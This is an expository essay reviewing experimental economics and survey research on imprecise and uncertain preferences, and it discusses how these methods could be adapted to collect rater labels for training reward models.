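An experiment by the economists Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) largely rules out forgetting as the explanation for changed valuations. They told participants that they would face the same choice between two lotteries three times in a row. They also gave the same participants repeated questions scattered among others, without warning. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reports that 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question when the repeats came in a row, and 90% did so when the repeats were further apart.

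People who switch when they know the question hasn't changed may be randomising deliberately. If only one of the three answers will count towards payment, choosing A twice and B once gives A a two-in-three chance. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who switched in one format tended to switch in the other, and concluded that much of the variation in ordinary repeated choices is deliberate too.

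Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and tracked their mouse movements. Switching rates were similar to the original experiment's, with 65% of the students switching at least once in the announced repeats and 84% in the spaced ones. Most switching happened on hard questions, such as a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94, with every payout equally likely.

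But the link between the two formats was weaker than in the original experiment. Switching in the announced repeats predicted switching in the spaced ones across all questions, but not among the hard questions alone. The overall correlation may have arisen only because students switched more on hard questions in both formats. In the spaced repeats, 24% of the students switched on questions where one lottery was plainly better. These switches look like mistakes, since nobody made them in the announced repeats. After the first choice in the announced repeats, the cursor took a much straighter path to the answer, as if the students had already made a plan. In the spaced repeats, the path stayed equally indirect each time. The missing correlation among hard questions could be due to the sample size of 49 students, but it is a reason not to assume that all switching has the same cause.

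Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, gave people a small financial reason to reveal when they didn't mind which option they got. They offered 175 students in China choices between one of two bets and a series of sure sums. The safer bet gave a 70% chance of ¥24, and the riskier one a 25% chance of ¥80. Students could pay ¥0.10, less than two US cents, to pick the option they wanted, or let a computer pick at random for free. They also valued each bet on a scale of probabilities. Across all these tasks, 77.7% of the students let the computer choose at least once.

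Saving the fee can't explain most of this. Someone who put a precise value on a bet and cared only about average winnings would let the computer choose only if the sure sum was within ¥0.20 of that value, a range of at most ¥0.40. Outside that range, choosing at random would lose them half the difference between the two options on average, which is more than the fee. The students randomised over ranges that averaged ¥1.35 for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the riskier one.

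The students also chose directly between the two bets nine times, with other choices in between, and about half of them did not always pick the same one. The models of incomplete preferences that Shi and colleagues tested predict that only people whose two ranges overlapped would vary, because anyone else could rank the bets. But 28 of the 56 students with overlapping ranges chose inconsistently (50.0%), as did 60 of the other 119 (50.4%). With groups of this size, the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 16 percentage points.

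This result is evidence against the idea that unsure people choose less consistently, but the test was indirect. The ranges measured how precisely students knew what each bet was worth to them in yuan, while the repeated choices only required them to pick the bet they wanted. A student could be unsure whether the riskier bet was worth ¥12 or ¥18 and still know that they preferred the safer one.

The results are more encouraging when people set odds for the same pair they later choose between. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Arts and others in which people who gave an option a higher probability tended to choose it more often. Adeney describes a similar finding by Feldman and Rehbeck that the way people mixed two lotteries correlated with their repeated choices between them.

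People sometimes choose these mixtures even when they are sure. When Rehbeck and Stelnicki let people mix two plain sums of money, more than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum. Nobody can be unsure which of two sums is larger, so some people must mix for other reasons, perhaps because the screen offers the option.

Adeney tried to work out why people mix options by asking 900 online participants to do it twice. They first set the odds between two lotteries, A and B, and then between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had just made. For example, a participant might give A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, then face a choice between A and that mixture. If they made the mixture because they liked it better than either lottery alone, they should now give it a 100% chance. If the 70% instead reflects how often A seems better to them than B, A should also usually seem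 better than a mixture that contains some of B, so they should give A more than a 50% chance.

Participants could also skip a question and receive a lottery that the experimenter had fixed in advance but did not reveal. Adeney treats skipping as a sign that people didn't know their preference. Participants skipped between 10% and 15% of the questions in the first part. About half of their answers put all the weight on one lottery. Of the answers that split the weight, between 75% and 80% fitted the account based on how often each lottery seems better, and fewer than 15% fitted a liking for the mixture itself. Random answers would fit the first account roughly half the time, so the result is well above chance but less strong than it first appears.

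The low rate of skipping is consistent with the 87% who marked an interval in Nottingham. A response table contains dozens of comparisons, and marking just one as unsure creates an interval. Skipping Adeney's question also meant accepting an unknown lottery, and many people who felt unsure would presumably rather set rough odds themselves.

### Preference reversals

In 2007, Butler and Loomes made the strongest claim for the importance of imprecision, arguing that it helps to explain preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Their two bets had the same chances and amounts as those in the Chinese experiment, but paid in Australian dollars. Participants compared each bet with one alternative at a time, using the scale of two definite and two unsure answers, so even unsure participants showed which way they leaned.

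Butler and Loomes found that people were less precise about the money value of the riskier bet, which could lead to reversals. Suppose someone thinks any value between $9 and $12 is reasonable for the safer bet, and any value between $7 and $19 for the riskier one. They could easily choose the safer bet and then price the riskier one at $15. The opposite reversal would be less likely, because they would have to price the riskier bet near the bottom of its range. Shi and colleagues replicated the basic pattern and printed the original percentages beside their own.

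| Bet chosen | Bet valued higher in money | Butler and Loomes | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Safer | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Safer | Riskier (or equal) | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Riskier | Safer | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Riskier | Riskier (or equal) | 30.3% | 38.8% |

In 2011, Butler and Loomes extended the argument to violations of expected utility theory, which holds that people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. One violation is the common ratio effect, which Cubitt and colleagues reproduced. When they compared participants' valuations of £22.50 for certain and an 80% chance of £30, 79% preferred the safer option. When they divided both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%, only 31% did. Under the theory, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change which option a person prefers.

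Butler and Loomes had looked only at totals for the whole group and accepted that their data could not settle whether imprecision caused the violations. Cubitt and colleagues tested whether the people with wider intervals were also the ones who violated the theory. They ran 24 such tests on the common ratio effect and a related one, and found a significant link at the 5% level in two. Chance alone would produce about one, and the two significant results came from the same pair of adjacent questions. They also tested whether people ranked a series of lotteries in a consistent order. Almost 90% of participants failed to do so at some point. In the one part of the series where interval width mattered, people with wider intervals were inconsistent less often. With only about 40 people in each test, the researchers could have missed a moderate link, but imprecision is unlikely to be the main cause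 of these violations.

This result doesn't refute the 2007 argument, because Cubitt and colleagues compared valuations with other valuations, whereas a preference reversal is a conflict between a valuation and a choice. Shi and colleagues tested that conflict directly. They simulated each student drawing a value for each bet at random from their own range and choosing according to the same ranges. These simulations produced reversals, in either direction, in about 10% to 25% of cases, compared with a real rate of 47.5%. When the simulations instead took the probability of choosing each bet from the nine direct choices, the rate was 40% to 43%. Shi and colleagues concluded that people's choices are partly random and also depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

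Noise could also explain this mismatch. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that choices and valuations can disagree even if people's preferences never change, if one method is noisier than the other. Suppose a lottery is worth £21 to someone and the alternative is a sure £20. If the errors in their choices have a standard deviation of £4, they will take the money about 40% of the time. If the errors in their valuations have a standard deviation of £1, they will value the lottery below £20 only about 16% of the time. An experimenter might conclude that this person is more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although their preference is the same in both cases.

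Noise of this kind can explain only a limited gap between the two methods. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a person will favour the option they really prefer more than half the time by both methods. Their two probabilities of favouring the safer option are therefore on the same side of 50% and differ by at most 50 percentage points. The same limit applies to a group's averages. In the Chinese experiment, 56.6% of students chose the safer bet and 18.3% valued it more highly, a gap of 38 points, which steady preferences with noise could produce. The gap for Butler and Loomes is 56 points, slightly over the limit before allowing for sampling error.

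Such a generous limit rules out very little. O'Donoghue and colleagues also applied stricter versions of the limit to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones, and found that between 80% and 90% were still compatible with steady preferences. But the more recent experiments collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a much more sensitive test. When the researchers divided these data into 84 groups and assumed that preferences and errors followed normal distributions, they rejected steady preferences in about 80% of the groups. These rejections could instead mean that the assumption of normality was wrong. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest, so the difference had no consistent direction.

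If preferences were steady, the same data would imply that choices are noisier than valuations. An interval that a person marks on a money scale would then tend to understate how inconsistently that person chooses between two options. Either way, reversals are poor evidence of how unsure people feel, since both noise and the way of asking can produce them in people who feel quite sure.

### Whether unpaid reports can be trusted

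Participants may have marked some unsureness in the unpaid middle column just to be helpful, and one pattern in the Nottingham results looks suspiciously like this. The researchers used five lotteries with the same average payout but increasingly wide gaps between the prizes. Interval width rose from £1.00 for the narrowest gap to £6.55 for the widest, but was always between 25% and 27% of the gap. Participants who habitually marked about a quarter of the column, whatever its length, would produce the same figures.

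Results from other lotteries count against this explanation. The list of sure sums was the same length for every lottery that paid either £22.50 or nothing, but the average interval was £2.80 when the chance of winning was 99% and £5.40 when it was 75%. Participants marked nearly twice as much unsureness on an identical list, so they must have been responding to the lottery. This makes sense, since a near-certain prize is easier to value.

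Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond choice*, tested another kind of unpaid report. They asked 138 people to make 100 choices between lotteries and to show their strength of preference with a slider. As participants moved the slider away from the centre, its label changed from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and "very much better". One of the choices counted for real money, but how far they moved the slider did not affect their pay. In some pairs, one lottery was the same as the other except for a bigger prize or a better chance of winning. If the reports reflected strength of preference, participants should have moved the slider further when the improvement was larger.

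People stated stronger preferences for larger improvements in all eight comparisons that Butler and colleagues made within the same group, each significant at the 1% level. The pattern also held between groups, where it is harder to explain as participants trying to look consistent. One group of 69 compared improved versions of a 15% chance of £15, and another group of 69 compared improved versions of a 35% chance of £35. When the improvement added 15p to the average payout, 39 people in the first group called the better lottery only "slightly better". When it added 35p, 32 people in the second group did. The number fell to 15 in the first group for £1.50, and to 7 in the second for £3.50. These figures are for prize increases that were easy to see on the screen.

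The slider was still insensitive to some changes. When the extra prize in the first group rose from £1 to £10, 32 of the 68 people with usable answers stayed in the same category. The slider also may not always have measured strength of preference. Participants pushed it to the end 1,359 times, and in 883 of those cases one lottery was indisputably better. Butler and colleagues suspect that some people were expressing confidence that they had chosen correctly. A 16% chance of £15 is certainly better than a 15% chance, but hardly "very much better". So unpaid reports can be informative even when people use the scale to answer a different question from the one the experimenter asked.

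Shi and colleagues examine unsureness more directly, because they collected unpaid reports of confidence as well as the choices that cost ¥0.10. The range of sums over which students said they were less than fully sure averaged ¥1.84 for the safer bet and ¥6.23 for the riskier one. These ranges were about a third wider than those over which the same students let the computer choose. Some of the extra width may be the harmless exaggeration that sceptics worry about, but some students may have felt unsure and still wanted to choose for themselves. Students with a weaker desire for control did randomise more.

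Students who reported being unsure over wider ranges also tended to randomise over wider ranges, with rank correlations of 0.30 for the safer bet and 0.32 for the riskier one. The ranges matched better in position than in width, with correlations for the safer bet of 0.53 between the lower ends and 0.63 between the upper ends. Students' unpaid reports were thus a fair guide to where they would stop caring enough to pay for a choice, but a rougher guide to the width of that range.

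## Ways to collect unsure and interval judgements

A response table suits lotteries because anyone can compare a gamble with a sum of money. Raters of model answers usually compare two texts, and there is no obvious list of prices to put in a table. Economists and survey researchers have developed several other ways to ask people how unsure they are, and most could be adapted to pairs of answers.

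### "Equally good" and "can't tell"

The simplest change is to give raters separate buttons for indifference and uncertainty, as Cohen, Jaffray and Said did in *Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty* (1987). A version for model answers could ask "Which answer is better overall?" and offer four replies:

- A is better.
- B is better.
- They are equally good.
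- I can't tell which is better.

If the only extra button is "not sure", a rater who thinks "Hello" and "Hi" are equally good has to press the same button as a rater who can't weigh kindness against accuracy. A separate "equally good" button lets a developer distinguish the two. The developer can also check some of the "equally good" judgements with the small-improvement test, by slightly improving one response and asking whether the rater now prefers it.

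People differ in how readily they use such buttons. Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2009), in *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences*, model this with a personal threshold. They assume that a person estimates, with some error, how much more one lottery is worth than another, and reports indifference when the estimate is small:

report indifference if −τ ≤ d + e < τ

Here d is the true difference in value, e is a normally distributed error and τ is the threshold. If d is £1 and the errors have a standard deviation of £4, someone with a threshold of £2 will report indifference 37% of the time, and someone with a threshold of £1 will do so 19% of the time, although their preferences and noise are identical. So a rater who presses "equally good" twice as often as another may differ only in having a higher threshold. Hey and colleagues also admit that it isn't clear why anyone should report indifference,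 and that a threshold is only one way to model it.

### Payment ladders

A payment ladder is a list of rising sums on which people mark what they would definitely pay and what they would definitely not pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Hanley, Kriström and Shogren use the term "value gap" for the range between the largest sum someone is sure they would pay for an environmental improvement and the smallest sum they are sure they would not pay.

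In *What's it worth?*, Hanley and Kriström asked 783 residents of the Scottish seaside towns of Ayr and Irvine how much extra they would pay each year in water charges for cleaner bathing water at the local beach. They used a ladder of 19 sums, from £1 to £125. The interviewer asked whether the resident would definitely pay £1, then £2, and so on up the ladder until the resident said no. The interviewer then started from the top, asking whether the resident was sure that £125 was too much, and worked down until the resident was no longer sure. On average, the highest sum residents would definitely pay was £6.86, and the lowest they would definitely not pay was £12.66.

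Part of this gap comes from the spacing between sums on the ladder. Someone whose limit is exactly £8 would tick £7.50 and cross £10, the next sum up, giving a value gap of £2.50 even though they are sure about every sum on the list. The sums are further apart near the top, so a limit of exactly £80 would produce a gap of £23. This may help explain why Hanley and Kriström report that 781 of the 783 residents gave a range. But that figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that about 36% gave an upper limit of zero, since a limit of zero doesn't allow a range. Counting only the sums that people leave unmarked would avoid the spacing problem.

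Many residents also valued something other than what the researchers intended. Only 276 of the 783 said their highest tick was for the local beach alone. Others were thinking of all Scottish beaches or the environment in general, and some weren't sure. A rater who puts a price on a better answer could similarly end up valuing good answers in general rather than that particular answer.

People may also leave a sum unmarked because their answer depends on their circumstances. Hanley and Kriström suggest that people accept low sums and refuse high ones whatever happens, but reserve judgement on those in between until they know their future circumstances. Raters have similar reasons to hold back. For example, the better explanation of a tax rule may depend on whether the user is an accountant. A developer could resolve that doubt by putting the user's background in the prompt.

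The gap did vary plausibly with experience. In the researchers' regression, it was an estimated 7p narrower for each year a resident had lived in the area. The regression also implies that people who found the interview less interesting had narrower gaps, although the paper's text describes the opposite. If the regression is right, some bored residents may not have bothered to mark a wide range.

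### Confidence after the choice

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) leave the original task unchanged and add one question. Participants first said what a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were, in percent, that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around that figure. In problems about probabilities, they said how certain they were that the correct answer lay within a window of 2 percentage points around their answer. The more than 3,000 participants expressed some uncertainty in over 80% of the lottery decisions and over 90% of the probability problems.

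Enke and Graeber report a strong correlation between this uncertainty and how much people's answers varied when they faced the same problem again, but in the Nottingham study, the width of a person's interval only weakly predicted changes in their valuations. The wording may partly explain the difference. Enke and Graeber asked people how far off a particular number might be, which is close to asking them to forecast their own errors. The Nottingham participants had to decide for themselves what "not sure about my preference" meant.

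The confidence question doesn't isolate uncertainty about preferences. Enke and Graeber describe it as a composite measure, because people may be uncertain about what they want, how to do the calculation or what they remember. When the researchers made a problem harder by writing its probabilities as algebraic expressions, people reported more uncertainty. Likewise, a rater may report 60% confidence in a choice because the answers were long or technical. The lottery version also assumes that a true valuation exists, which isn't the case for someone who finds two options incomparable.

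In another version, described on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, participants gave a range that they were certain contained their best answer. A range only works when the answer is a number. When a rater chooses A over B, the natural follow-up is "How certain are you that you prefer A?" This question adds only a few seconds and, unlike a "not sure" button, doesn't replace the choice.

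### Lower and upper probabilities

Researchers could also ask raters, "At least and at most how many times in 100 would you pick A?" A rater with a clear view might answer 95 and 100, and an unsure one 30 and 80. Giving a range lets unsure raters avoid claiming more precision than they have.

Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, studied a survey in which Americans could give only one number for the chance of a future event. Many answers were multiples of 5 or 10. Rounding 48% to 50% does little harm, but Gouret was looking for "gross rounding", where someone gives one number although only a wide range would make sense.

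Gouret detected gross rounding by comparing two answers from the same person. The survey first asked for the lowest and highest values that a $1,000 investment in the stock market might have a year later. Suppose someone answered $950 and $1,150. The survey would next ask for the chance that the investment would be worth more than $900. Every value that this person considered possible is above $900, so the chance should be close to 100%. If the person says 50%, that answer can't reflect a precise belief. Gouret applied the method to questions about the stock market, personal income and Social Security benefits, and estimated that more than half of the 50% answers on each topic were gross rounding.

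A rater who says "50 times in 100" could mean that their choices would split evenly, that the answers are equally good, or that they have no idea which is better. Asking for a lower and an upper number helps to identify the last case, since a rater with no idea can say 0 and 100. Researchers who have only a single number can treat it as a range, but they have to guess the width. Treating every 50 as "no idea" would also be a mistake, because some raters mean one of the other two things.

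People also round their limits, and they don't always treat them as limits. Gouret describes an income survey by Dominitz and Manski in which people named their "lowest possible" and "highest possible" household income. The researchers later asked 200 of them for the chance that their income would fall below the lowest figure, and the median answer was 20%. Another question asked for the chance of falling below the highest figure, and the median among 221 people was 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of exceeding it. Dominitz and Manski concluded that people use "lowest possible" to mean "fairly unlikely to be lower". Gouret thinks the mismatch could equally show that respondents had no precise probabilities in mind. Either way, it would be unwise to train a reward model as if a rater's "at least 40" ruled out 39.

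The wording about repeated picks is also flawed, because a rater who always chooses the longer cover letter can truthfully answer "at least 100 and at most 100" while having no idea which letter is better.

### Paying for an honest range

None of these methods gives people a financial reason to report their range accurately. For a single probability, experimenters can use a payment formula that gives people the highest expected payment when they answer honestly. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, cite a proof that no continuous formula can reliably do the same for a range, and use bets instead.

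In their example, a participant sees four chips drawn from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, with each chip put back before the next draw. One of the four is green. If the participant thinks the next chip has a 50% to 90% chance of being yellow, that implies a 10% to 50% chance of it being green.

An older method looks for an urn of red and blue balls, with known numbers of each, that makes a bet on red as attractive as a bet on yellow. This number of red balls is hard to interpret, because it also depends on how cautious the person is. Abdellaoui and colleagues assume that people judge a bet by the weighted chance

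α × lower probability + (1 − α) × upper probability

where α is the weight on the worse case. With α = 0.6, our participant would treat yellow like a 66% chance and green like a 26% chance. But someone with a much narrower range for yellow, 65% to 75%, and α = 0.9 would give exactly the same two figures. The older method can't tell the unsure person from the cautious one.

The solution is an urn whose contents are only partly known. For example, it might hold 100 balls, of which at least 50 are red and at least 10 are blue, with no information about the other 40. The chance of drawing red is then between 50% and 90%, which matches the participant's range for yellow. The participant should therefore be indifferent between betting on red and on yellow, and between betting on blue and on green, however cautious they are.

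Only one urn normally passes both tests. Let x be the difference between the urn's lower limit for red and the participant's lower limit for yellow, and let y be the difference between the two upper limits. Indifference between red and yellow requires αx + (1 − α)y = 0, and indifference between blue and green requires (1 − α)x + αy = 0. Unless α is one half, the only solution is x = y = 0, so the urn's range must equal the participant's.

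In the experiments, participants found this urn as follows:

1. They chose between bets on the bag and bets on an urn. The computer changed the urn in response to their choices and narrowed down the range over at most 12 rounds.
2. The computer displayed the result on a slider with two markers, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue balls.
3. Participants moved one marker while the other stayed fixed. At each position, the screen highlighted the bet that their earlier answers implied, and they could change it. They then did the same with the other marker and confirmed the result.
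4. At the end, the computer picked one of these choices at random, and the participant played the bet they had selected. A winning bet paid €20, on top of €10 for taking part.

If the bet was on the urn, the participant counted out the known balls, and the rest came from an urn whose contents they didn't know.

Moving one marker at a time gives participants a reason to report honestly. If the minimum for blue stays at 10 and the minimum for red rises to 60, the urn offers a chance of red between 60% and 90%. That is better than the participant's 50% to 90% for yellow, so they should bet on the urn. If the minimum for red is only 40, they should bet on the bag. Anyone who reports a switching point other than 50 risks having to play the worse bet. A calculating participant could still gain by reporting a range of exactly 0 to 0, 0 to 100 or 100 to 100, because the report determines which choices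 the computer can draw. Only one participant reported such ranges for more than half of the questions.

The researchers ran three experiments with 233 students. One used bags of chips, and the others asked about winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney and about marks in business-school entrance exams. Nearly everyone gave some ranges wider than zero, including 99 of the 101 students who judged the bags. In that experiment, each student gave ranges for three bags through bets and for three others by setting two markers on a slider, with no payment for accuracy.

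| Share of green chips drawn | Number of draws | Median width from bets | Median width when stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 48 points | 50 points |
| 25% | 20 | 33 points | 50 points |
| 25% | 100 | 10 points | 27 points |
| 50% | 4 | 64 points | 50 points |
| 50% | 20 | 48 points | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 | 10 points | 50 points |

The ranges from bets narrowed as the evidence grew, as they should, but the stated ranges barely changed. The median stated range was exactly 50 points in five of the six rows, which suggests that many students marked a familiar width instead of thinking about each bag. Abdellaoui and colleagues are more positive. They regard stated ranges as a fair approximation for groups, but accept that they exaggerate imprecision when people have plenty of information. Students' imprecision under one method was only weakly related to their imprecision under the other,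 with a rank correlation of 0.23. The correlation might have been higher if each student had judged the same bags both ways.

The bets would be impractical for most developers. The sessions lasted about an hour and began with a video and comprehension questions, which 19 people failed in the bag experiment alone. Each of the remaining students then used the bets to give only three ranges.

### Whether the bets could work for preferences

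Drawing a chip settles a bet on a yellow chip, and weather records and exam results settled the other bets. No draw or record can show whether a rater really prefers a kind reply to a blunt one, so the experimenter would have to base the bet on something else.

The rater could instead bet on other people's choices, for example that most of a panel will prefer the kind reply to the blunt one, and the experimenter could later count the votes. But this would measure the rater's beliefs about the panel, not their confidence in their own preference. A rater who is sure that the blunt reply is better may have no idea how others will vote.

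Asking raters to bet on their own future choices doesn't work either, because someone who stands to win €20 by choosing A next week will choose A to get the money. Even without the money, they would only be predicting the random variation in their choices.

The method transfers better to doubts about facts. If a rater can't choose because they don't know the date of a treaty, they can bet on whether a historian will confirm the date in answer A. A careful experiment could use such bets to estimate how much of a rater's uncertainty comes from not knowing the facts.

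More fundamentally, the method needs a known range to match against the unknown one. An experimenter can provide this with an urn in which the chance of drawing red is between 50% and 90%, but nobody knows how to write a pair of answers for which a given rater's strength of preference falls between two known limits.

Researchers can still use incentives to elicit preferences when people receive what they choose. The Chinese students who could pay ¥0.10 to pick a bet themselves had a reason to pay only if they cared which one they got. In a similar test, people with a real question could either pay a few pence to choose between two answers or let a computer choose for free. Nobody would have to check later whether they had chosen correctly. Hired raters are harder to test this way because they are usually judging answers to somebody else's question and lose nothing if the worse answer is chosen.

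### Willingness to pay for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, used money in labelling model answers for a different purpose. Their labellers picked the better of two answers and then entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though nobody actually paid. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs and estimated, without timing themselves, that entering an amount made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer.

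A reward model can learn directly from the amounts. In place of the cross-entropy loss, training minimises

(r_preferred − r_other − w)²

where w is the amount entered. A difference worth 5 should then produce five times the score gap of a difference worth 1. One pair in the data consisted of a full explanation of data structures and a spreadsheet error message, and the labeller's amount was 6.34. Another had two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", and the amount was 0.13. With plain clicks, each would count as one win.

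To test whether the amounts were meaningful, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on amounts and another on clicks, then used both to predict the amounts for unseen pairs. The squared error of the model trained on amounts was 55.92% lower, so the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn and that clicks don't fully capture. But only that model had trained on the kind of number it had to predict, so the result can't show that amounts record people's preferences more accurately than clicks do.

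In a second, more informative experiment, labellers judged individual answers and also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. In 401 such cases, training on amounts favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on clicks. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases. The labeller liked the model favoured by amounts at least as much in 44 of these, and the model favoured by clicks in 16, with ties counted for both. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

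The amounts measure strength of preference but reveal little about how unsure the labeller is, because the labeller has to name a winner and a single price. Suppose the rater who was certain about the spelling mistake values the correction at 50p. The rater comparing two replies about a bereavement thinks the right reply would be worth £5 more than the wrong one, but gives A only a 55% chance of being right. If this rater averages the two possibilities, A is worth 0.55 × £5 − 0.45 × £5 = 50p more than B. Both raters enter 50p, and the reward model learns the same gap from both. Whitfill and Slocum's theory doesn't represent the second rater's doubt, because it assumes that people can rank any two options or call them equal.

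The amounts are noisy, partly because the published data mix labels given in money with labels that express each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. The researchers propose dividing each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which corrects for people who name large sums for everything. But this also removes any real difference in importance between the sets of pairs that different labellers happened to receive. On a small set of shared pairs, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

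Researchers disagree about whether prices are noisier than choices. Hey and colleagues compared pairwise choice with three ways of pricing lotteries and found that choice was generally the least noisy. O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed data that suggest choices are noisier than prices, if preferences are steady. Hey and colleagues also advise against using preferences measured by one method to predict behaviour in another setting, which is a reason to record the rater's choice alongside any price.

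### One pair judged in four ways

Suppose a user asks for a message declining a friend's wedding invitation. Answer A is long and warm, and answer B is short and plain. The rater leans slightly towards A but doesn't know which is better.

In a forced choice, the rater clicks A, and the label is 1. Nothing in it reflects the doubt.

If the screen has a "not sure" option, the rater presses it. The label now records the doubt but not the lean towards A.

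For a response table, the rater imagines that they asked for the message themselves and will receive the chosen answer along with any money shown. Each row offers a choice between A and B plus a sum, which rises from £0 in steps of 50p. The rater marks "not sure" on the rows from £0 to £2 and is sure of preferring B from £2.50 upwards. Asked to draw a line where they would switch, they choose A up to 50p and B from £1, so they lean towards A by somewhere between 50p and £1. Because they were already unsure at £0, a second table, which adds the money to A instead, is needed to find where their doubt begins. The rater is unsure when A comes with 50p or £1, and sure of preferring A at £1.50. Their unsure range therefore runs from £1 added to A to £2 added to B.

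Finally, the rater says they would pick A between 40 and 75 times in 100. This range records both their doubt and a mild lean toward A, since more of it lies above 50 than below.

Two other raters show how much each method can distinguish. One is sure that A is slightly better, and the other is sure that the answers are equally good.

| Method | Unsure, leaning towards A | Sure that A is slightly better | Sure that they are equal |
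|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A | A or B |
| "Not sure" option | Not sure | A | Not sure, for lack of an "equal" button |
| Response tables | Unsure from A + £1 to B + £2 | Prefers A at £0 and B with 50p added | Prefers whichever answer comes with money |
| Times in 100 for A | 40 to 75 | 98 to 100 | 50 to 50 |

The forced choice can give the same label for all three raters. Only the response tables show that the second rater considers the difference trivial. An answer of 98 to 100 picks could equally come from someone who thinks B is dreadful. The tables also distinguish most clearly between the first and third raters, because a small sum settles the choice for someone who is indifferent. However, they are slow, since a single pair takes 21 rows to cover the range from £5 added to A to £5 added to B. The question about 100 picks needs only two numbers, but the third rater's "50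 to 50" depends on choosing at random. If the same rater habitually clicked the warmer answer, they would say "100 to 100".

### Paying raters to skip

If a company pays raters a few pence for each label and nothing for a skipped question, an unsure rater earns more by guessing than by admitting doubt. But if skipping pays as much as answering, a rater could skip everything.

*Double or Nothing*, a 2015 crowdsourcing paper by Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou, proposes a payment rule that encourages workers to skip questions when their confidence is below a threshold T. The employer chooses T and hides some questions with known answers among the rest. The worker starts with a small sum. Each correct answer to a hidden check question multiplies the sum by 1/T, each skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer to any of them reduces it to zero.

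Suppose T is 0.75 and the starting sum is £1. Each correct answer multiplies the sum by 1/0.75, or about 1.33, so three correct answers bring it to £2.37. Answering would multiply expected pay by 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for a worker who is 60% sure, so they should skip, but by 1.2 for a worker who is 90% sure, so they should answer. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives workers this incentive and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted check question wrong. In preliminary experiments with over 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell at the same or lower cost.

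The calculation assumes workers care only about average pay. Because one mistake costs them all their pay, cautious workers will skip even when they are fairly confident, so their skips will reflect their attitude to risk as well as their doubts.

A more basic problem is that check questions are hard to find for preferences, because "Which message is better?" may have no right answer, unlike "Which of these cities is further north?" An employer could use pairs on which experts agree, but those pairs least need a "not sure" option. Raters would also learn to skip when they can't guess what the experts think, even if they know their own preference. Paying for agreement with other raters creates the same temptation. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour plus a bonus for "accuracy as measured by congruence", which gives a rater with unusual tastes a reason to hide them.

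### When "not sure" is the easy answer

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters hope to avoid non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no underlying opinion. But Jon Krosnick and colleagues argue in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002) that the option invites people to stop thinking, because it lets those with real but half-formed opinions avoid the work of expressing them.

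In nine experiments across three household surveys, people chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education, when the question came late in the survey and when they made little effort. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the option had mainly removed meaningless answers. For reward modelling, this suggests that at least some raters who press "not sure" could have usefully indicated which response they leaned towards.

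Raters differ from survey respondents in ways that weaken the analogy. A developer sees hundreds of judgements from the same rater and can notice when "not sure" becomes more common towards the end of a shift. Removing the option won't necessarily make a lazy rater think, because clicking the first answer takes just as little effort and is harder to detect. Consistency over time may reflect a habit instead of a real opinion.

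It is safest to ask raters for their choice first and then how unsure they are, as Enke and Graeber do. Raters then save no effort by answering "not sure", and the developer still learns which way they lean, which is the information Krosnick and colleagues fear losing. Raters can still rush the second question. When Abdellaoui and colleagues asked for a single probability on an unpaid slider that started at zero, just under 10% of the answers stayed very close to zero, even though green chips had made up at least a quarter of the earlier draws. A developer can catch some of this rushing by including a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a full answer and a spreadsheet error message. A rater who reports serious doubt about those pairs is probably not reading them.

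## What a single forced choice cannot record

Most developers don't ask raters how unsure they are. They have only the clicks, and very different raters can produce the same clicks.

### Four sources of the same labels

Suppose a developer collects many forced choices between answers A and B, and 60% of them favour A. At least four different situations could explain this split.

| Source of the clicks | Why 60% favour A | What might help |
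|---|---|---|
| Noisy raters who slightly prefer A | Their errors are large compared with their preference | More labels, to average out the errors |
| Unsure raters | They are sure of A on 20% of occasions and otherwise toss a coin: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 | A "can't tell" option |
| A divided population | 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | Finding out who wants which answer |
| Inattentive raters | They read properly a quarter of the time and then pick A 90% of the time, but otherwise click at random: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 | Better pay or closer checks |

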